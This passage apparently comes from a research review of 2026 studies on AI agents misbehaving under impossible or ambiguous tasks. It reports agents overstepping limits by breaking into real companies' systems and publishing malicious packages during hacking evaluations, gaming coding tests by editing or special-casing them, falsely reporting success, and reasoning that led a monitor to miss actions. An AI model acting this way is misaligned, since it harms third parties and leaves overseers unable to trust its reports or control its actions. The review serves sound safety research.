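Agents also make false claims about everyday tasks. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested 16 models on jobs such as changing a password, then added complications, such as an acquaintance asking for a change the user did not want, or an error message that left it unclear whether an action had gone through. With all the complications present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and the share of runs in which the agent falsely claimed to have succeeded or taken an action rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. These shares are close to the failure rates of 30.5% and 68.7%, which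 suggests that agents seldom admitted failure, though they may not always have known that they had failed. Lia and Dipta classify runs that end without any report to the user as a separate fault, abandonment.

### Stopping safely, and what it would cost

A good employee given an impossible task stops and explains why. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was expanding its training of models to do the same. Its automated graders reward a model for correctly recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary. This training would address both the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and false reports of success by other agents, because it rewards reporting the problem honestly.

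Giving that reward, however, requires knowing which tasks are impossible, and the developers of ExploitGym had included impossible tasks unintentionally. If the grader gives the reward too easily, a model may learn to call difficult tasks broken, which would add to the complaints about laziness. But the model has little reason to stop trying if the grader is too strict.

Even an honest model may find it hard to tell when a task is impossible. Suppose that 22% of tasks are impossible and that each attempt at a solvable task has a 1% chance of success. After 20 failures, about the number of sheets people used on the tracing puzzles, the probability that a task is impossible has risen only to 26%. Someone who always gave up at that point would abandon 82% of solvable tasks. After 300 failures the probability is 85%, and after 650 it is over 99%. But if each attempt at a solvable task has only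 a 0.1% chance of success, the probability after 650 failures is just 35%, so an agent that declared a task impossible at that point would be wrong about two times in three.

Claude's advance on the 167-year-old mathematical problem is a case where stopping early would have been a mistake. The work included 650 failed ideas, and a limit of 20 attempts would have ended it after 3% of them. A model trained to recognise hopeless tasks might well have judged the problem hopeless, because people had failed to solve it for so long.

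Persistence was so valuable in mathematics partly because a wrong idea wastes some computing time but harms nobody, so there is little reason to limit attempts beyond the cost of computing. An agent that can reach other people's computers may do damage on any attempt, whether or not its task can be solved. A single limit on attempts would be either too strict for the mathematics or too loose for the hacking. OpenAI is also training its models to stay within their original task and permissions during long runs, even when they come across exposed passwords or persuasive fellow agents. If that works, an agent could keep trying for as long as its user is willing to pay, and a developer would need a strict limit on attempts only where even permitted actions can do harm.

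## Anthropic's replay of a Claude incident, 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar incidents and found four in which Claude models had broken into the computers of real organisations. These agents did not coordinate, so mutual influence explains much less here than it did at OpenAI. Anthropic then replayed some of the same situations many times to see how often its models would do the same thing again.

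The results help show whether a violation was a lapse or came from a disposition, which is nearly impossible to test in a person. An employer who catches a careful bookkeeper fudging a receipt can't recreate the same bad week a hundred times, erase the bookkeeper's memory each time, and count the fudged receipts. The employer can check the bookkeeper's record, but most of it comes from easier weeks.

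### Four incidents in seven runs

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. In each, the model's task was to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions did not specify which computers were off limits. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A single copy of the model worked on each run for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

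Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents in July. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name was almost identical to the fictional target's. An internal research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the machine down. It went looking for the machine and broke into an unrelated company's systems.

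In September, Anthropic added a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. After accidentally cutting off its own target, the model tried eight times to quit the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it went on to break into an outsider's machine.

In the other three incidents, the models turned to outside systems after failing to find the hidden text or losing their target. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within the first 70 of its 1,881 actions, before any long series of failures. Its persistence mattered later, when it had trouble registering an account and needed more than 1,300 further actions to publish the package. A person with the same idea might well have given up during registration.

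Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and missed the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, but this result doesn't show how many milder ones there were, if any.

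### How resampling works

A copy's next step depends on the model's weights and the text in its context: its instructions, its reasoning so far and the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic had kept both, so it could restore the situation almost exactly.

Researchers resample a run by cutting the transcript off at a chosen moment, such as just before a harmful act, and having the model continue from there. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the continuations differ. To see several further steps, researchers have a second model simulate replies from the computers the first one tries to reach, so that no real system is affected. An AI grader then records whether the model committed the act. After many repetitions, the share of continuations containing the act estimates how likely it was at that moment.

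The researchers can also change one thing in the transcript, such as a clue that the target is real, and repeat the procedure. If the share changes, the clue probably made a difference.

A lapse should seldom recur under resampling, while an act that comes from a disposition should recur often. Anthropic resampled three of the runs for one step each, from just before the model committed itself to a harmful plan or first engaged an outside system. It also had newer models continue the same transcripts. The table gives the approximate share of continuations that went ahead:

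| Model continuing the run | Mythos 5's run | Opus 4.7's run | Research model's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model from the incident | 77% | 83% | almost 100% |
| Opus 5 | 0% | about 50% | almost 100% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 15% | 18% | 25% |

None of the three original violations looks like a lapse. The results for Opus 5 also show how much a model's disposition can depend on the kind of situation. A tester with only Mythos 5's transcript would have concluded that Opus 5 reliably holds back, and a tester with only the research model's would have concluded the opposite.

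But each resampled continuation starts from everything the model did before the cut, so a model may go ahead partly because the transcript shows it already heading that way. Anthropic therefore also built a simulated version of the exercise, in which models started afresh and the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These actions included faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system.

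Training can change this disposition. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks meant to teach it appropriate limits. Some of these tasks were deliberately impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, partly because staff found it much more usable and partly because of weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training was less inclined to argue its way around evidence or rules, averaging 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

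### Which evidence changed the models' behaviour

In a test that followed Mythos 5 for five steps, researchers added technical signs that it was on the real internet. The share of continuations in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When researchers told it outright, in a single line, that the machine was live on the public internet, it stopped trying to publish the package by the original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of continuations.

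Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission more than to evidence that the company was real. When researchers asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Adding a record of a long-established business therefore made almost no difference. The model engaged the company's systems in 67% of continuations with the record and 69% without it. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining cases involved only reading. A note from the user prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero.

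A human security tester would probably have known, without being told, that a real company outside the exercise was off limits. Opus 4.7 seems to have had the same norm, since it obeyed once someone stated it, and it conceded every time researchers asked that nobody had authorised the attack. But without prompting, its reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time in resampled continuations.

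Stated rules also became less effective within a few steps. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of continuations. When the model had taken one more step after the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and after three steps, in 40%. Anthropic did not report longer gaps, but if the decline continues, a rule stated once at the start of a run with nearly 2,000 actions may have little effect by the end. The formula for repeated attempts does not account for this effect of persistence, in which the model's own activity can weaken the instruction meant to restrain it.

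When researchers paused the transcript soon after Mythos 5 had settled on its plan and asked whether it might be affecting real systems, it acknowledged this up to 88% of the time. Several hundred actions later, it almost never did, although the evidence had not become weaker. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each result from the run in isolation judged 79% of them to come from real systems, while the copy in the incident had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. All the copies had the same weights, so the difference came from what the copy in the incident had already done and written.

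### The model that stopped

The internal research model eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. The model was the newest of the three Anthropic had examined, and the only one to stop on its own after recognising that a target was real. Anthropic cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

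Resampling made the stop much less reassuring, because it suggested that the model was disposed to carry on. When researchers returned the model to the point where it had recognised the company and let it take up to ten further actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of continuations. The evidence that the company was real did matter, because the rate fell to zero when researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one. But the model stopped reliably only when researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the target was real.

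Anthropic points out that a model with a small chance of stopping at each point may be likely to stop eventually. If each stretch of ten actions carries an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about 94% of copies will have stopped after 500 actions. If instead 5.5% of copies always stop and the rest never do, only 5.5% will have stopped by then. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth. Even under the first, the model could do a great deal of damage before it stopped.

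The research model stopped much more readily when it had an easy way to do so. In another test, researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In runs that started where it discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four steps every time. The students who traced unsolvable puzzles could ring a bell to leave, but the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to leave and couldn't. Some of what looks like tireless persistence in these incidents may therefore have come from the lack of a working exit.

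### A rare situation and a common response

Seven runs among 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. As a base rate, that would make Claude far more law-abiding than any human workforce. But an overall rate is the product of two quantities:

overall rate = how often the situation arises × how often the model commits the violation when it does

The total number of violations doesn't show how often the model breaks the rule in a given situation. Seven violations could come from about nine runs in a situation where it does so 80% of the time, or from 700 runs in one where it does so 1% of the time.

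Suppose a company gives 1,000 copies a task that happens to put them all in that situation. Based on the overall rate, the company would expect almost no violations, but it would get about 10 if the response is rare and about 800 if it is common.

The violation rate within the dangerous situation also determines how strongly violations cluster. Suppose many copies receive the same task, and tasks of that kind very rarely contain the situation. If one copy commits the violation, the situation must be present, so every other copy's chance of committing it rises from almost zero to the rate within the situation. By the formula used for the human studies, the correlation ρ is almost equal to that rate. At a rate of 0.8, 1,000 copies are equivalent to little more than one independent worker.

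The four Opus 4.7 runs are consistent with copies of a model responding alike, because all four had the same task and attacked the same company. Anthropic reported that all four eventually recognised the company as real and that none stopped for that reason. The four runs don't show how often copies would attack, because Anthropic was searching for attacks and its count may not include runs in which a copy found the company and left it alone.

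A better figure comes from a July 2026 test in which UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had several models attempt a hacking exercise, this time deliberately giving them access to the live internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the limits of the test in one of 35 runs.

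In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises, each of which began with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs.

| Runs or transcripts counted | Number | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
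| Runs in Anthropic's first search | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Mythos 5 in UK AISI's live exercise | 43 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated exercises | 100 scenarios | 60% |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's recreated exercise | 150 | 82% |

The first two rows combine many models, and each study counted somewhat different acts, so only the large differences are meaningful. The live figure may be lower than the simulated ones because some copies found a permitted way forward and didn't need to break a rule. The live figure would then be a rate per task, while the simulated figures are closer to a rate per opportunity. With only 43 runs, the true live rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 35%. Even 10% is millions of times higher than the rate across all of Anthropic's transcripts.

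### How far to trust the replays

Anthropic's recreated exercise was a simulation, and in every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning treated at least part of the setting as fake. In about three-quarters of those runs, it treated everything as simulated, and in the rest it thought the computers were real but the people were bots or actors. The 82% is therefore not the rate at which Mythos 5 would harm people it believed to be real.

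That is less reassuring because the model can't be relied on to recognise real people. During the actual incident, it also said, wrongly, that it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same problem when they replayed the most serious run from UK AISI's live exercise, in which Mythos 5 had targeted a real software developer. They made up to 16 changes to the summary of the model's earlier work to indicate that the developer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked directly it usually said that this would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

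This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement about the real internet was enough to end the original attempt. The difference may be due to where the evidence appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model had read, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary of past work. Anthropic's test with reminders suggests that older information has less effect.

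The percentages depend heavily on the setup. Opus 5 did severe harm in 31% of runs in Anthropic's exercise but tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of UK AISI's. For Mythos 5.1, the figures were 33% and 0.3%. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, and its exercise used an AI auditor that tried to draw out misconduct. The newer Claude models were also more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, which may have made them look better than they are. Both studies still found Mythos 5 the worst of the models they compared.

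Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, but METR had published no findings from it by early December 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they relied on that report alone.

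### Hacking tests and ordinary work

Anthropic thinks this conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its released products also have safeguards that it turns off for hacking tests. One of these, which screens risky actions in Anthropic's coding agent, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A separate monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

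According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), hacking tests are also unusual because they select for persistence and for creativity in getting around obstacles, and because companies run them many thousands of times. With so many runs, an agent is likely to meet a rare fault at some point, such as an open internet connection or a missing target, and a persistent agent is more likely to find a way to exploit it. An agent given a few solvable tasks a day in an office would meet such faults much less often.

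But the tendency to cross boundaries also appears outside hacking. Anthropic simulated tasks in software engineering, data work and system maintenance that no model could finish without probing or breaking out of its permitted workspace. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. For the older models, ordinary work may be safer mainly because it seldom leaves an agent stuck like this. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions behind its hacking results, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, arise in real use.

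## Experiments with coding tasks that cannot be passed honestly

In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, impossible tasks, long runs and shared training all influenced behavior at once, and OpenAI's agents could also read one another's messages. Researchers can separate these influences with small programming tasks that nobody can complete within the rules. They give many copies of a model the same task, change one condition at a time and count how many copies cheat.

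Each task comes with a specification, which describes what the program should do, and a set of tests, which compare the program's output with expected answers. Researchers alter a test so that it contradicts the specification. For example, the specification might require a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test passes only if the function returns false for 7. A program that follows the specification fails that test, so an agent can pass every test only by violating the specification or tampering with the tests.

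### Retries and a way to stop

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) introduced the design that later studies have built on. They altered the tests for 103 hard competition problems and 349 repairs to real software, and told models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the repairs in which one expected answer was wrong, but on only 2.9% of the competition problems altered the same way. Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised a test's input or that gave a different answer the second time a test called it.

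Agents cheated more often on impossible versions of easy repairs than on impossible versions of hard ones. This counts against the idea that difficulty drives agents to cheat, although Zhong and colleagues point out that even a shortcut takes time to work out in a large program.

The experiments normally allowed up to ten submissions and showed the agent the test results after each failure. Compared with allowing a single submission, this raised the average cheating rate on one set of repair tasks from 33% to 38%. If each submission had carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, about 98% of runs with ten submissions would have included cheating. The small rise fits better with a pattern in which some combinations of model and task nearly always lead to cheating and others almost never do, so retries add few new cases of cheating. The comparison is not a clean test of persistence, though,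 because agents could run the tests themselves before submitting, so a run with one submission may have included many attempts.

Giving models a way to stop made much more difference. The standard instructions told models to stop at a faulty test, but the software kept returning failed submissions and prompting them for another. In another version, a model could submit a phrase asking for human help, which ended the run at once. The cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model, with only a small loss of performance on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Most of the cheating by the two OpenAI models therefore depended on the lack of a working way to stop. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried eight times to quit had the same problem.

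### What happens inside a model as it fails

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used some of these tasks in the experiments described earlier, where a "going badly" pattern in a model's activations grew with repeated failure and subtracting it reduced cheating. Their other results complicate the link between persistence and violations, because in Qwen3.6-27B persistence with permitted methods went together with less cheating. When they subtracted a moderate amount of the pattern, the model still identified the contradiction between the tests, but the runs that did not cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the limit. When they added the pattern, the model abandoned honest fixes sooner and edited the test.

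Cheating also appeared to end the state that preceded it. After Qwen tampered with a test, the pattern's strength fell from a peak of 6.5% of the overall size of the activations to 0.8% at the end of the run, close to its level on solvable tasks. In runs where Qwen kept failing without cheating, it ended at 5.6%. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues warn that if training also rewards the cheat, repeated failure could become more likely to lead to cheating.

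Suppressing the pattern completely would be a poor remedy. At twice the moderate dose, Qwen stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed when the results in front of it showed a failure.

Other models behaved differently from Qwen. GPT-OSS-20B received problems that it could solve honestly, along with a forbidden function that returned the answer. The pattern was high throughout the runs where it cheated, instead of building up, and was just as high in runs where it failed without cheating. Subtracting the pattern reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating. The models may differ because GPT-OSS acts almost continually with little reasoning in between, whereas Qwen reasons at length.

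A third model, Gemma-4-31B, showed a smaller build-up on the impossible tasks. On a business assignment where it could open a competitor's work, most runs that cheated did so after one rejection or none, and changing the pattern had no effect. The instructions left it unclear whether opening the file was allowed, so Gemma may not have treated this as cheating. Counting failures would therefore help predict violations by some models but not others, and only for acts the model treats as forbidden.

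### Large differences between models, small effects of pressure

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) asked whether theories of human crime predict when models cheat. One theory holds that people turn to forbidden means when strain builds up, and another holds that a capable guardian deters them. The researchers wrote 20 small coding tasks, each with four correct tests and one faulty test. The instructions told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

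Five models did every task under six conditions, for 600 runs in total. The instructions either applied no pressure, gave the agent a history of repeated failure and criticism, or threatened it with shutdown. Half of the runs also included a notice that a human auditor would review every change. Ozer and Nti registered their predictions before collecting the data, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

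Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their 240 runs and reported the faulty test in 238. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%. By the formula used earlier for ρ, the choice of model accounts for about 54% of the variation in whether a run included cheating, the type of pressure for about 1%, and the auditor notice for less than 1%.

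Pressure raised cheating somewhat and the notice lowered it, as the theories predicted, but neither effect was statistically reliable after Ozer and Nti corrected for testing several predictions at once. Among the three models that cheated, a history of failure raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the shutdown threat left it nearly unchanged at 67%. That difference would fit the findings on Qwen's activations, but the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs a new test.

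The auditor notice reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate from 97% to 75% but had no effect on DeepSeek's or Qwen's. DeepSeek considered the risk of detection in 53% of its cheating runs with the notice, compared with 18% without it.

Ozer and Nti later added two models. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs and never clearly told the user about the conflict. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120, but it explained the conflict clearly in 70 of those and asked for a corrected test. Across the five models that cheated, the written reasoning identified the conflict in 97% of cheating runs, so ignorance of the rule explains very little of the cheating.

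Asking models about their conduct would not have revealed these rates. In an earlier part of the study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each answered 200 written dilemmas about shortcuts at work and never chose the shortcut. A company that screened models by interview would have rated both as highly as the two Claude models.

### How much one sentence can change

Ozer and Nti then told agents in advance how to handle a conflict. They added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that agents should leave a contradictory test failing and explain why, and assured them that reporting the conflict was acceptable. Each of the seven models completed 40 runs with this addition, and none cheated in any of the 280 runs.

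Eighty of those runs came from the Claude models, which had no cheating to eliminate, so the evidence comes from the other 200, where the rate had been 88% under matching conditions. Zero violations in 200 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, or 15 violations among 1,000 copies, but even that would be far below 88%. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from cheating in every run to never cheating. Its copies come very close to the all-or-none case in the earlier arithmetic, with the outcome depending on a line in the instructions.

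Zhong and colleagues had found a similar swing in 2025. On one set of competition problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% when told to stop if a test was flawed. The strict wording was less effective on o3, whose rate fell from more than 85% to 33%.

One objection is that these agents were hardly breaking a rule. Ozer and Nti's original instructions made passing every test the condition for acceptance, without saying whether the tests or the specification took priority. An agent that fitted its code to the faulty test may have been resolving a contradiction in its orders, and Kimi K3's open explanations suggest that it made this kind of judgement call. Gemini's silence is harder to excuse, because a competent person given contradictory orders would be expected to mention the contradiction. The percentages are therefore more reliable as evidence of how models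 resolve a conflict that their instructions don't address than as rates of deliberate wrongdoing.

Other tasks avoid the contradiction by making the shortcut optional. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build statistical models that predicted accurately on a public test set. The researchers planted shortcuts, such as near-copies of the test cases in the training data, that would raise the public score but fail on new data. Across seven AI models, agents cheated in 57.1% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%. Adding a rule against such shortcuts reduced the average by only 6.2 percentage points.

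Both studies tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its cheating did not decrease under Prasad and colleagues' rule, but it disappeared under Ozer and Nti's. This may be because Ozer and Nti told agents exactly what to do with the faulty test and promised to accept an honest report, whereas Prasad and colleagues still asked for the highest possible score, so their prohibition left the agent's goal unchanged.

The results also show that agents cheat when honest work is possible. On the two tasks that an agent could do reasonably well honestly, 82.5% and 72.5% of runs used the shortcut. On the third, the data were pure noise and no honest method could beat guessing, yet the judges counted only 16.3% of runs as cheating. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Agents often read the answers in the noise task, but the judges counted this as cheating only if the final solution relied on those answers.

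### Agents that see one another cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads between agents. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked, and about 80% were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on problems from Zhong and colleagues' set. Every agent's instructions forbade the cheat and told it to stop and explain if it could not complete the task properly.

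When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Imitation did not cause all of the cheating in teams. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. None of these agents had seen anyone cheat, so the shared sentence was a common cause. A single sentence can therefore increase cheating as well as reduce it.

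These experiments can therefore separate two influences that were mixed together in the OpenAI incident. Researchers can measure the effect of a common cause by changing the instructions while the record stays empty, and they can measure contagion by changing what the record shows while the model, task and instructions stay the same.

The table applies the formula for ρ to both, on the assumption that a whole population of copies is equally likely to be in either condition.

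| What all the copies share | Share that cheats | Correlation ρ | Independent workers equivalent to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions without or with a rule that the specification takes priority (five models) | 88% or 0% | 0.8 | little more than 1 |
| Instructions with or without a sentence on how work is accepted | 44% or 6% | 0.2 | about 5 |
| A record showing an accepted cheat or only honest work | 94% or 4% | 0.8 | little more than 1 |

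The first two rows are common causes and the third is contagion. Either kind of influence can therefore make a thousand copies behave almost like one worker. For comparison, the same calculation gave about 0.3 for two of Milgram's settings. But the researchers chose these conditions to test for large effects, so the figures show how strong such influences can be rather than their typical strength.

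### Why the cheat spreads, and what stops it

A cheat in the record could influence an agent by showing that the system tolerates cheating or by showing how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that followed the example fell from 96% to 68%. The drop suggests that approval matters, but most agents still cheated without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that then saw it cheated.

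Seeing an accepted cheat influenced agents mostly while it remained in their context. In one experiment, agents that had seen one moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. On that problem, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new copy therefore removes most of this effect, but it doesn't change a disposition in the weights.

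To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

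The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates contagion. After the first round, cheating neighbours were no longer randomly assigned, and agents in later rounds were more likely both to have one and to have seen honest code fail. The initial 11% is also about 21 of the 191 ordinary agents in each network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of those early cheats must have had another cause. Vaid's follow-up suggests that seeing honest teammates fail was one, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six fail, compared with none of those with an empty record.

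On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheater. Cheating evidently spreads only on tasks where agents are already inclined to cheat. A company that found no spread on one task could still see cheating spread widely on the next.

Warnings reduced cheating, but they worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. An honest agent could post a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. After reading this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% did if the system had already accepted it. In a larger team with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. A similar note in the record made almost no difference, perhaps because agents looked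 mainly at the code beside it.

The models also differed in how readily they copied an accepted cheat. When shown one, GPT-4.1 increased its cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. Its resistance may be specific to that model or setting. Vaid cites a separate study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

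### Current rates across different kinds of work

An agent that never cheats on faulty tests can still cheat on other work. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents assignments in ten categories: mathematical research, locating photographs, creative writing, drawing, tedious calculations, protein design, office work, board games, forecasting and software repair. In most categories, the agent could come across a clue to forbidden help, such as a colleague's submission or a file containing the answer. The researchers counted following the clue as cheating, but not merely finding it. In the forecasting category, they measured how far an agent shifted its estimate to please the user.

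Phan and colleagues avoided obviously impossible tasks because an agent might reasonably decide the assignment was broken and try to repair it. They also left most rules unstated and relied on context, such as a job interview, to make clear that the work should be the agent's own. This makes their tasks better suited to studying unspoken requirements than tests that state the prohibition.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. As with the cancelled gym booking, the agent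 fulfilled the request in a way that harmed a third party.

The first three columns of figures below come from Phan and colleagues. The last comes from Gray Swan's results, as reported in InternetUA's Ukrainian news article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | All ten categories | Mathematical research | Software repair | Ordinary tasks (25 scenarios) |
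|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 10% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 0% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 53% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 5% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 15% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the coding experiments described here, but in 62% of the mathematical research runs it tried to use a proof it was supposed to find itself. GPT-6 Astra never cheated on software repairs and always cheated on tedious calculations. A model's overall cheating rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, just as how often people cheat depends on the temptations they face. The models' ranking is somewhat more stable, since Claude Opus 5.5 does much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 in both sets of results.

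The newest models cheat even less often on Gray Swan's tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Google's new Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Phan and colleagues reported a 72% cheating rate for the earlier GPT-6 Sol, but they tested it on different tasks, so comparing that rate with GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% cannot show how much the model improved.

A low average can hide a strong disposition to cheat in particular scenarios, as with the overall rate in Anthropic's transcripts. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model with a 4% chance of cheating in every scenario.

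Studies also define cheating differently. In the hacking tests described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers counted a run as cheating if the model went outside its stated scope or broke an explicit rule. Phan and colleagues also counted breaches of unstated rules. An employer who wants to know the violation rate for a particular job needs a test that resembles the job and counts what the employer would regard as a violation.

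### The missing human comparison

None of these studies reports giving the same tasks to people, and Vaid states that no humans took part. The results can therefore show that one model cheats more than another, or that a sentence changes how often a model cheats, but not that any model cheats more than a programmer would.

The human rate could be high. Tests often contain mistakes, and programmers routinely correct them. A programmer who had to make every test pass before a deadline might well edit the faulty test or write a special case for it, and might forget to tell a colleague. The lying rate of roughly 50% in the average die-roll experiment can't be used as an estimate, because those participants faced a different temptation and had no contradictory instructions to resolve.

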